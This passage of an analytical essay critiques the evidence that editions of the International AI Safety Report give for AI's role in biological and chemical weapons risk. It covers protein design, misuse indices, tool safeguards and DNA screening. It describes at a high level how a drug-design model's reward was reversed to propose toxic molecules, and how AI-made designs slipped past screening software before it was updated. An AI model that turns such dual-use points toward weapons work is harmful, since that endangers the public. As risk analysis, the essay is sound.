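
Bengio reported that AlphaProteo can design proteins that attach to their targets up to 300 times more strongly than existing alternatives. Stronger binding could let a medicine work at a lower dose. The share of targets that a protein occupies is

*C* / (*C* + *K*)

where *C* is its concentration and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. Binding 300 times more strongly means that *K* is 300 times lower. Suppose *K* is 300 units for an older medicine and 1 unit for a new one.

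| Concentration | Targets occupied by the older medicine | Targets occupied by the new one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.3% | 50% |
| 30 units | 9% | 97% |
| 2,700 units | 90% | Almost 100% |

The advantage is very large at low doses and nearly disappears at high ones. "Up to" also means 300 is the best result, not a typical one. And a protein can bind strongly to its target without any useful effect, so binding strength is only an early measure of success.

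EVEscape predicts which changes to a virus are likely to help it evade immunity. According to the text of the January 2025 edition, it predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. In the chart, the same figures are the share of common mutations predicted. The text probably overstates the result, because a variant usually carries many mutations, and predicting individual mutations is easier than predicting the whole combination.

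A hit rate is also hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. If 50 mutations became common, a tool with a 66% hit rate would have found 33 of them. That would be impressive if the tool had flagged 100 mutations in total, but much less so if it had flagged 1,000. Vaccine developers could use the shorter list to prepare for several possibilities at once.

Both results show that the tools had become better at ordinary biology, some of which could be misused, but neither came from a test of weapons development.

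### A generated virus

A more striking example in the 2026 edition is a viral genome generated by AI. King and colleagues produced it with a biological foundation model, which others can adapt to many tasks, and reported the work in a September 2025 preprint. The virus infects bacteria, not people, which Bengio and colleagues call an important caveat.

The result shows that a model can produce a whole working genome, which is much harder than designing one protein, but not that the same method would work for a virus that infects humans. Some developers exclude such viruses from their models' training data, and researchers could not test the method on them without serious legal and safety problems.

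Bengio and colleagues then made a stronger claim, that some models can design novel pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. They cited a 2025 paper by Youssef and colleagues, *Computationally Designed Proteins Mimic Antibody Immune Evasion in Viral Evolution*. As its title indicates, the paper is about designed proteins that imitate one property of evolving viruses, their ability to evade antibodies. The citation is weak support for a claim about whole pathogens or overall harm, because a protein that evades antibodies is not a pathogen.

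The edition also says that AI-generated designs often fail, so scientists need to test them to find the ones that work. If one design in 20 worked, a laboratory would have to test about 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. The need for this testing is another reason to expect these tools to help established laboratories most.

Genome models also have technical limits, and being able to write plausible-looking DNA does not mean they can predict what it will do. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a November 2025 comparison in which general-purpose DNA models did worse than specialised ones at predicting how active genes would be and which mutations would change that activity. In 2024 some researchers had expected general models eventually to outperform narrow ones in biology, and further training may still close the gap on these tasks.

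### Thirteen tools behind a percentage

The 2026 edition's figure that 23% of leading tools have high misuse potential comes from the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The edition adds that 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential were fully open source. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, reports that the index's researchers found 1,107 tools across 76 countries and chose 57 leading ones to assess in detail.

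RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the numbers behind the ratings, from which the other counts follow.

| Finding | Number of tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rated "Red", or high concern | 13 of 57 | 23% |
| Rated "Amber", needing individual follow-up | 15 of 57 | 26% |
| At least one open-source component | 47 of 57 | 82.5% |
| Fully open source, among "Red" tools | 8 of 13 | 61.5% |

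The 61.5% therefore represents eight tools. If the assessors had classified one of them differently, the figure would have been 54%. The 23% also cannot be applied to all 1,107 tools, because the researchers chose the 57 for being advanced.

*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, explains that the index considers a tool's capabilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and its availability. If easy availability counted towards a "Red" rating, it is unsurprising that many "Red" tools are open. Policymakers can still use the 61.5% figure to see what share of these tools can no longer be recalled, but it is poor evidence that dangerous tools are more open than others.

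Comparing the tools' capability with their accessibility is a better test. The index found no correlation between the two, which suggests that developers were not systematically holding back the riskier tools. However, a correlation would have to be about 0.36 or stronger for a study of 57 tools to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the index could have missed a weak tendency towards caution.

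The index does not name the tools that it assessed in detail. This avoids giving attackers a list of useful tools, but it also prevents outside scientists from challenging a rating. RAND plans to replace the one-off index with a continuously updated observatory, which will publish summaries and share detailed assessments only with trusted government users.

### Asking for a design in plain language

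Design tools would widen access more if people could use them without training. AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, might make this possible. A user would describe a goal in ordinary words, and the agent would choose the software, run it and explain the results.

The May 2024 interim report said that the integration of chatbots with biological design tools was limited, and that people would probably still need technical expertise to use what the tools produced. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report said that developers were connecting chatbots to some design tools, but that using them together effectively still required technical knowledge. The 2026 report said that AI agents could operate specialised tools, "making them more accessible to lower-skill users".

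That phrase describes a likely effect, but the edition includes no measurement of it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge later in the section that little research exists on how much more accessible the tools have become, and that the effect on risk is unclear. They cite Peppin and colleagues, who concluded in a 2024 review of the available literature that the biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. The review predates many of the agents in question, so it is better evidence of a research gap than of what agents can do for a novice today.

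In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI did much better than those without it at biology problems on a computer. This result is some help here, but the problems had known answers. In a more direct trial, people without training would design a harmless protein, such as an enzyme for washing powder, using either a design tool alone or a design tool and an AI agent. A laboratory would then test which proteins worked.

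NTI reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have made computational biology more accessible, because a researcher can give general directions and leave the agent to write, run and correct the code. The same scan found that some companies' policies were slowing public access to agents that use biological tools. Interviewees also suggested that safeguards often hindered beneficial work. A company that controls an agent can thus restrict some uses of a biological tool that has no safeguards of its own, but not when people run an open-weight agent themselves.

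The risk also depends on which tool the agent operates. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, focuses on tools that contribute materially to design, engineering or experimental planning, especially when agents run them. It leaves out many tools used for defence and analysis. Counting every biological tool an agent can use would therefore exaggerate the risk.

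### AI "co-scientists"

A "co-scientist" is a system that reads research papers, proposes hypotheses and plans experiments. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that some could independently do work that had taken teams of experts weeks or months. They were more cautious elsewhere in the update, describing AI systems as useful research assistants but "not yet autonomous scientists". One autonomous system they discussed had produced papers with shallow literature reviews and many failed experiments.

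The 2026 edition claims that AI co-scientists can rediscover unpublished findings. Rediscovery is a good kind of test, because a model cannot have memorised a result that nobody has published. But a scientist who already knows the answer can help the system by choosing a promising question and supplying the relevant background. Readers also need to know how often the systems failed, since three successes in five attempts would be much more impressive than three in 200.

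Both references for this claim, a paper on Google's co-scientist and a paper on OpenAI's GPT-5, are marked with asterisks. Both papers are about helping top scientists, which fits the view that AI makes experts more productive. They give little reason to think that a novice could use a co-scientist to do an expert's work.

### Laboratories run by machines

In automated laboratories, robots handle the samples and software uses each result to choose the next experiment. These laboratories could matter more to novices, because they might partly make up for the lack of physical skill that held back both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

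The January 2025 edition gives an example in which such a system completed 20 rounds of design improvement in two months, which would have taken people six to 12 months. Without interruptions, the machines would have needed only one or two weeks. Bengio named machine failures as one obstacle to full automation.

In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote customers, could cut some experiments from months to hours. In the interim edition, Bengio had reported that experts were unsure whether progress in automating chemistry would carry over to biology, because living systems are harder to work with.

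Cost is another limit. Bengio thought only the most advanced malicious groups could afford large-scale automation of their own, although cloud laboratories might partly change that. Customers of a cloud laboratory do not need to own robots or know how to handle a pipette, but they do have to deal with a company, which can check who they are and what the experiment is for. Whether cloud laboratories make misuse easier depends largely on how well those checks work.

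Bengio also cited studies suggesting that robots can capture some of the fine movements that novices traditionally took years to learn. Nobody had systematically tested this for the skills involved in weapons development. The editions therefore show that automation speeds up some research in well-equipped laboratories, but they do not establish whether it would let an untrained person do work they could not do before.

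### Safeguards for models that do not chat

Chatbot developers can try to block requests about weapons. Bengio explained in January 2025 that this works less well for protein design tools, because the full range of dangerous outputs is hard to define and many of them overlap with useful medicines.

Rules written for chatbots may also miss these tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that the computing power used in training may be a poor guide to a biological tool's risk. Self-regulation is also less likely to succeed for biological tools, because many research groups in different countries make them, whereas a handful of companies make the leading chatbots.

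Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguard. Their source, Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, gives the figure as fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. It also reports that the most capable models tend to have more safeguards, which the 2026 edition leaves out.

Epoch AI's larger survey found safeguards on 3.2% of models, but most of those were general language models such as GPT-5. Its percentages imply roughly these numbers:

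| Type of model | Number surveyed | Number with any safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leading language models | 22 | 21 (95%) |
| Other biological models | 1,174 | 17 (1.4%) |

The survey used AI to extract information from most of the papers, and its staff checked every reported safeguard by hand. This check helps catch falsely reported safeguards, but not those the AI overlooked or the developers never mentioned.

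A low percentage of tools with safeguards is also less alarming if most tools could do little harm. For example, a model that predicts how the body absorbs a cancer drug may not need a biosecurity safeguard. The share of high-concern tools with safeguards would be more informative, but neither count measures it.

One of the main safeguards is to exclude data on dangerous pathogens from training, so that the model performs poorly on them. By the survey's percentages, only about six of the 17 protected biological models do this, including Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, and the open version of ESM3. Epoch AI did not test how well the exclusions work, and warns that further training can restore the missing ability if the developer has released the model's weights. Bengio noted in January 2025 that researchers had already retrained some models, for beneficial purposes, on viral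 data that the original developers left out. Data exclusion therefore protects a model better if it stays under its developer's control.

Developers can also restrict access, as Google DeepMind does by offering AlphaProteo only to selected researchers. This keeps the model from being publicly available, but it also excludes scientists who have good reasons to use it, and it protects less if someone releases a similar tool openly. Restrictions can also loosen over time. *Nature* reported in 2024 that AlphaFold 3 had become more open.

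The 2026 edition states in a box that "most biological AI tools are open-weight", which suggests that access controls could do very little. The newer survey found open weights for about 23% of models, the code needed to run them for 58%, and training data for 46%. The two sources may differ partly because the researchers counted different tools and defined "open" differently. Policymakers should be cautious about the word "most", because by the survey's count a rule on sharing weights would affect fewer tools than the word suggests.

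### Screening DNA orders

Safeguards can also apply after someone has made a design. Many companies that manufacture DNA compare each order with known biological hazards before filling it. This check works whether the customer used an open tool, a restricted one or no AI at all.

AI design tools complicate screening because they can produce a sequence that looks unfamiliar but is meant to work like a known hazard. The January 2025 edition describes a study in which some screening software missed a large proportion of such designs. After the researchers updated the software, it detected around 97%. The study appears to have been published as a 2025 paper in *Science* by Wittmann and colleagues, which the 2026 edition cites on screening.

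This evidence is unusually practical because the researchers found a weakness and largely fixed it. The remaining 3% is not the chance that a dangerous order leads to a weapon, since many AI designs do not function and the customer would still have to do all the later work.

Screening also has to avoid too many false alarms. Suppose ten orders in a million are dangerous, and the software catches 97% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 10,000 harmless orders to find nine or ten dangerous ones. A company might be tempted to make its software less sensitive to save money.

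The 97% figure also does not cover companies that do not screen. A legal requirement could make those companies screen if enough countries adopted it, but better software could not. Bengio and colleagues present screening alongside measures that do not depend on recognising a dangerous design in advance, including disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

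## Chemical weapons

Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report assess biological and chemical weapons together, but much of the evidence about AI and biological weapons is hard to apply to chemical ones. For example, evidence about screening DNA orders does not apply to nerve agents, because making them takes no DNA.

The May 2024 interim edition left out chemical weapons because of "insufficient scientific work". It still cited some chemistry research, including work on automating chemical synthesis with language models and a study in which a model generated plausible toxic molecules. These few demonstrations show what the tools can do, but they are not enough to estimate the risk of a weapon.

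In a box in the January 2025 report, Bengio wrote that "growing evidence" showed AI lowering some barriers to "chemical and biological weapons development". Almost all of the new evidence concerned biological weapons. The two studies that best support the chemical half of the claim were already in the bibliography of the interim edition, published eight months earlier.

### The chemical claims of January 2025

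| Claim | Evidence behind it | Subject of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help people find other ways to acquire controlled chemicals | A language model connected to chemistry software | Chemicals |
| Tools meant to reduce toxicity can increase it | A demonstration from 2022 | Chemicals |
| AI has become better at predicting how proteins bind small molecules | AlphaFold 3's accuracy of 90%, against 42% before | Chemicals, including medicines |
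| Language models improve on experts' plans for chemical and biological weapons | OpenAI's tests of o1 | Biology |
| AI lowers some barriers to producing and delivering both kinds of agent | Mainly protein design and o1's test scores | Mostly biology |
| Some tools can create toxins | A model that designs venom components | Toxins |

The claim about plans is the least supported by its evidence. Raters preferred o1's plans 72% of the time, but those plans were for biological threats, and OpenAI's conclusion that o1 could help experts was also limited to biological threats. Some of OpenAI's laboratory tasks may have involved chemistry, because Bengio mentions instructions that failed to warn of an explosive intermediate. But that omission is a flaw in the model's instructions, so it is hardly evidence that they were helpful.

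The title of the January 2025 chart refers to "biological and chemical weapons tasks", but all six of its language-model tests are labelled "bioweapon". Its closest equivalent to a chemical test is AlphaFold 3's prediction of how small molecules attach to proteins. Many poisons and medicines work by attaching to proteins in the body, so better predictions could help in designing either. They do not show whether a molecule is poisonous or whether anyone could make it.

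Bengio cited *Augmenting Large Language Models with Chemistry Tools* (2023), by Bran, Cox and colleagues, for the claim about acquiring chemicals. Their system, ChemCrow, connects GPT-4 to chemistry software. It planned the synthesis of several useful compounds, including an insect repellent, and had a robotic laboratory make them. It also checks whether a user is asking about a controlled chemical. This is good evidence that AI can plan a synthesis, but Bran and colleagues did not measure whether it helps people get around controls on weapons materials. The January bibliography lists the work three times, as a workshop paper, a preprint and a journal article, which makes the chemical literature look larger than it was.

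### A drug-design tool in reverse

The best-known chemical result comes from *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues. A Swiss government laboratory had invited a small American drug company to speak at a conference about how its technology could be misused. The company's program proposed new molecules and scored them, rewarding those likely to work as medicines and penalising those likely to be toxic. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents.

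The exercise, which did not require a chatbot, showed that predictions developed to keep medicines safe can also guide a search for poisons. The list included known agents, which is some evidence that the scores reflected real toxicity. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the changes to the tool as "trivial". That is fair for the software, but specialists made the changes, working with their own program.

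The researchers did not make any of the new molecules, so their toxicity remained a prediction. A search for the highest scores also tends to select molecules whose toxicity the program has overestimated. If predicted and true toxicity had a correlation of 0.6, molecules with a predicted toxicity 3 standard deviations above the mean would have a true toxicity only about 1.8 standard deviations above it, on average.

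The exercise also did not test synthesis, stability or delivery. A highly toxic molecule is of little use as a weapon if nobody can make it, it breaks down in storage, or an attacker cannot expose people to it. Suppose one molecule in ten would pass each test, independently of the others. About 40 of the 40,000 would then pass all three. If only one in 100 passed each test, the expected number would be 0.04. The large number of candidates is therefore very weak evidence of how many weapons the program had found.

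It is also unclear how much a new molecule would help an attacker, since the known agents are already deadly. Its main advantage might be that it does not appear on the lists that customs officers and suppliers check. Making it for use as a weapon would still be illegal under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Toxins

Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin, which comes from castor beans. The Biological Weapons Convention covers them all, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lists ricin among its most strictly controlled substances. Like other chemicals, toxins do not multiply or spread from person to person. But many are proteins, so some of the evidence from biology applies to them.

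Bengio reported in January 2025 that AI had made some proteins up to 60% more efficient, raised yields fourfold and made materials 20% more stable. He used these figures to support a claim about both chemical and biological agents. They could be relevant to protein toxins, although they come from work on ordinary proteins. They are not relevant to nerve agents, which are small molecules that chemists make in a different way.

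Both full editions cite ConoDL, a model that designs conotoxins, the toxins in cone snail venom. Anyone can download it. It also has an obvious peaceful use, because one conotoxin has led to a licensed painkiller.

Bengio and colleagues added in 2026 that tools can generate modified designs for known toxins, such as ricin. They cite the study of DNA screening by Wittmann and colleagues, who worked with designs on a computer and did not make the toxins. They also write that AI-generated designs often fail, citing an experiment on redesigned proteins by Ikonomova and colleagues (2025), *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. The evidence on design is therefore better for toxins than for other chemical weapons, but the evidence on whether anyone could use the designs is no better.

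### More careful wording in 2026

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that chemical evaluations had received "relatively less attention" than biological ones. They were also more exact about what the evidence covered. They limited the box's claims about expert-level scores and help for novices to biological weapons, and in the text they described Anthropic's trial as one on acquiring a bioweapon.

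The box opens with the claim that AI systems can provide detailed information relevant to both biological and chemical weapons. The matching passage in the text cites five company sources and two studies of biology benchmarks.

A 2024 article by Stendall, Martin and Sandbrink in *The Nonproliferation Review* is one of the few sources specifically about language models and chemical weapons. It covers how such models might help someone become capable of a chemical attack, which is close to the question the section is meant to answer. Bengio and colleagues cited it there only as evidence that people can get past a model's safeguards.

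Bengio and colleagues reported that some experts see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious obstacles to both biological and chemical weapons. But all three sources for this claim, including the review by Peppin and colleagues, are about biology. If biological evidence does not transfer to chemical weapons, that is a reason to discount reassuring claims based on it as well as alarming ones.

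### Why biology is a poor guide

Someone can grow a large quantity of a living organism from a small sample, but a chemist has to start with enough raw material for the amount they want to make. Governments can therefore make chemical weapons harder to produce by controlling sales of certain ingredients. If an attacker's obstacle is getting ingredients, a model that only improves the written plan will help less than a biological planning trial suggests. A model that found legal substitutes could help more, but ChemCrow is weak evidence that models can do this.

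In January 2025, Bengio cited the "relative ease of obtaining necessary materials" as a reason for concern about chemical and biological weapons, but also called restricted access to dangerous materials "a key defence". These statements can both be true, because the first compares these weapons with nuclear ones. However, someone who read only one of them could easily misjudge how much protection the controls give.

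Automation may make chemistry easier than biology for people without practical skills. In the interim edition, Bengio wrote that parts of chemical synthesis could already be automated, while experts were unsure whether this would carry over to work with living systems. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than those without it. That result may be a poor guide to chemistry, because a user's lack of practice matters less if a machine does the work. An attacker would still need access to such a machine, and a system that makes a small sample of insect repellent may not be able to make a large quantity of something dangerous.

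The worst possible chemical attack would also do much less harm than the worst biological one. If each person with an infectious disease passes it to two others, one case leads to more than 2,000 after ten rounds of transmission, whereas a chemical release harms only the people it reaches. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried both kinds of weapon in the 1990s. Its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. This is only one group, but its record fits the view that chemical weapons are easier to use successfully and less destructive at their worst.

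Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has 193 member states, and in 2023 it confirmed that they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Its inspectors are more likely to notice a state building a large production site than a few people in a rented workshop, so the treaty probably limits AI's effect on governments more than on small groups.

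### Pandemics first

In January 2025, Bengio criticised existing risk assessments for often focusing on very severe events such as pandemics. He argued that they therefore "overlook proliferation risks of chemical weapons and toxins", meaning the risks of these weapons spreading to more states or groups.

Some researchers make this choice deliberately. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, is one of Bengio's two sources and argues for first testing the abilities that could lead to a pandemic. In a made-up example, a chemical attack has a 1 in 100 chance each year and would kill 20 people, while a pandemic has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year and would kill 10 million. The expected toll is 0.2 deaths a year from the attack and 100 from the pandemic, so an organisation that can afford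 only one set of tests should choose the tests for pandemic risk.

Bengio's criticism is still fair, because the chemical attack is 1,000 times as likely under the same numbers. If AI doubled both chances, the first attack to involve its help would almost certainly be chemical, and evaluators who had tested only for pandemics would have little warning. Expected deaths also don't include the damage to the treaty if more governments acquired these weapons.

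### Chemical tests since 2024

In May 2024, a few days after the interim edition came out, the AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI Evaluations at AISI* reported that several models had answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training. The International AI Safety Report cited this result in January 2025, but listed it among studies of biological weapons.

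The institute's report of December 2025 came out too late for the 2026 edition. In it, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the specialists on questions about failed experiments. If that lead held for chemistry as well as biology, the models scored about 72% in chemistry, against the specialists' 38%. That would have supported a statement that AI can match chemists at written troubleshooting, which the edition could make only for biology.

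Developers have published less about chemical weapons than about biological weapons. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the benchmark that Ho and Berg compared to a science quiz, has 408 questions on chemistry and 1,273 on biology. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as an indicator for its combined biological and chemical category. A model can therefore receive stronger safeguards against chemical misuse even if no one has found that it is good at chemistry.

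The OPCW has held a conference on AI and set up a group of scientific advisers to study it. The group may be well placed to judge which tests would be realistic, but its advice is expert opinion rather than a measurement of what AI can do.

None of these tests compares people with and without AI on a chemical task. They would support a firmer statement about models' knowledge of chemistry, but not a conclusion about whether AI helps people make chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues mention synthesising a pharmaceutical as a possible harmless substitute task. If half the novices succeeded at such a task with the internet alone and 70% with AI, a trial would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is only slightly more than Hong and colleagues recruited for their biology trial.
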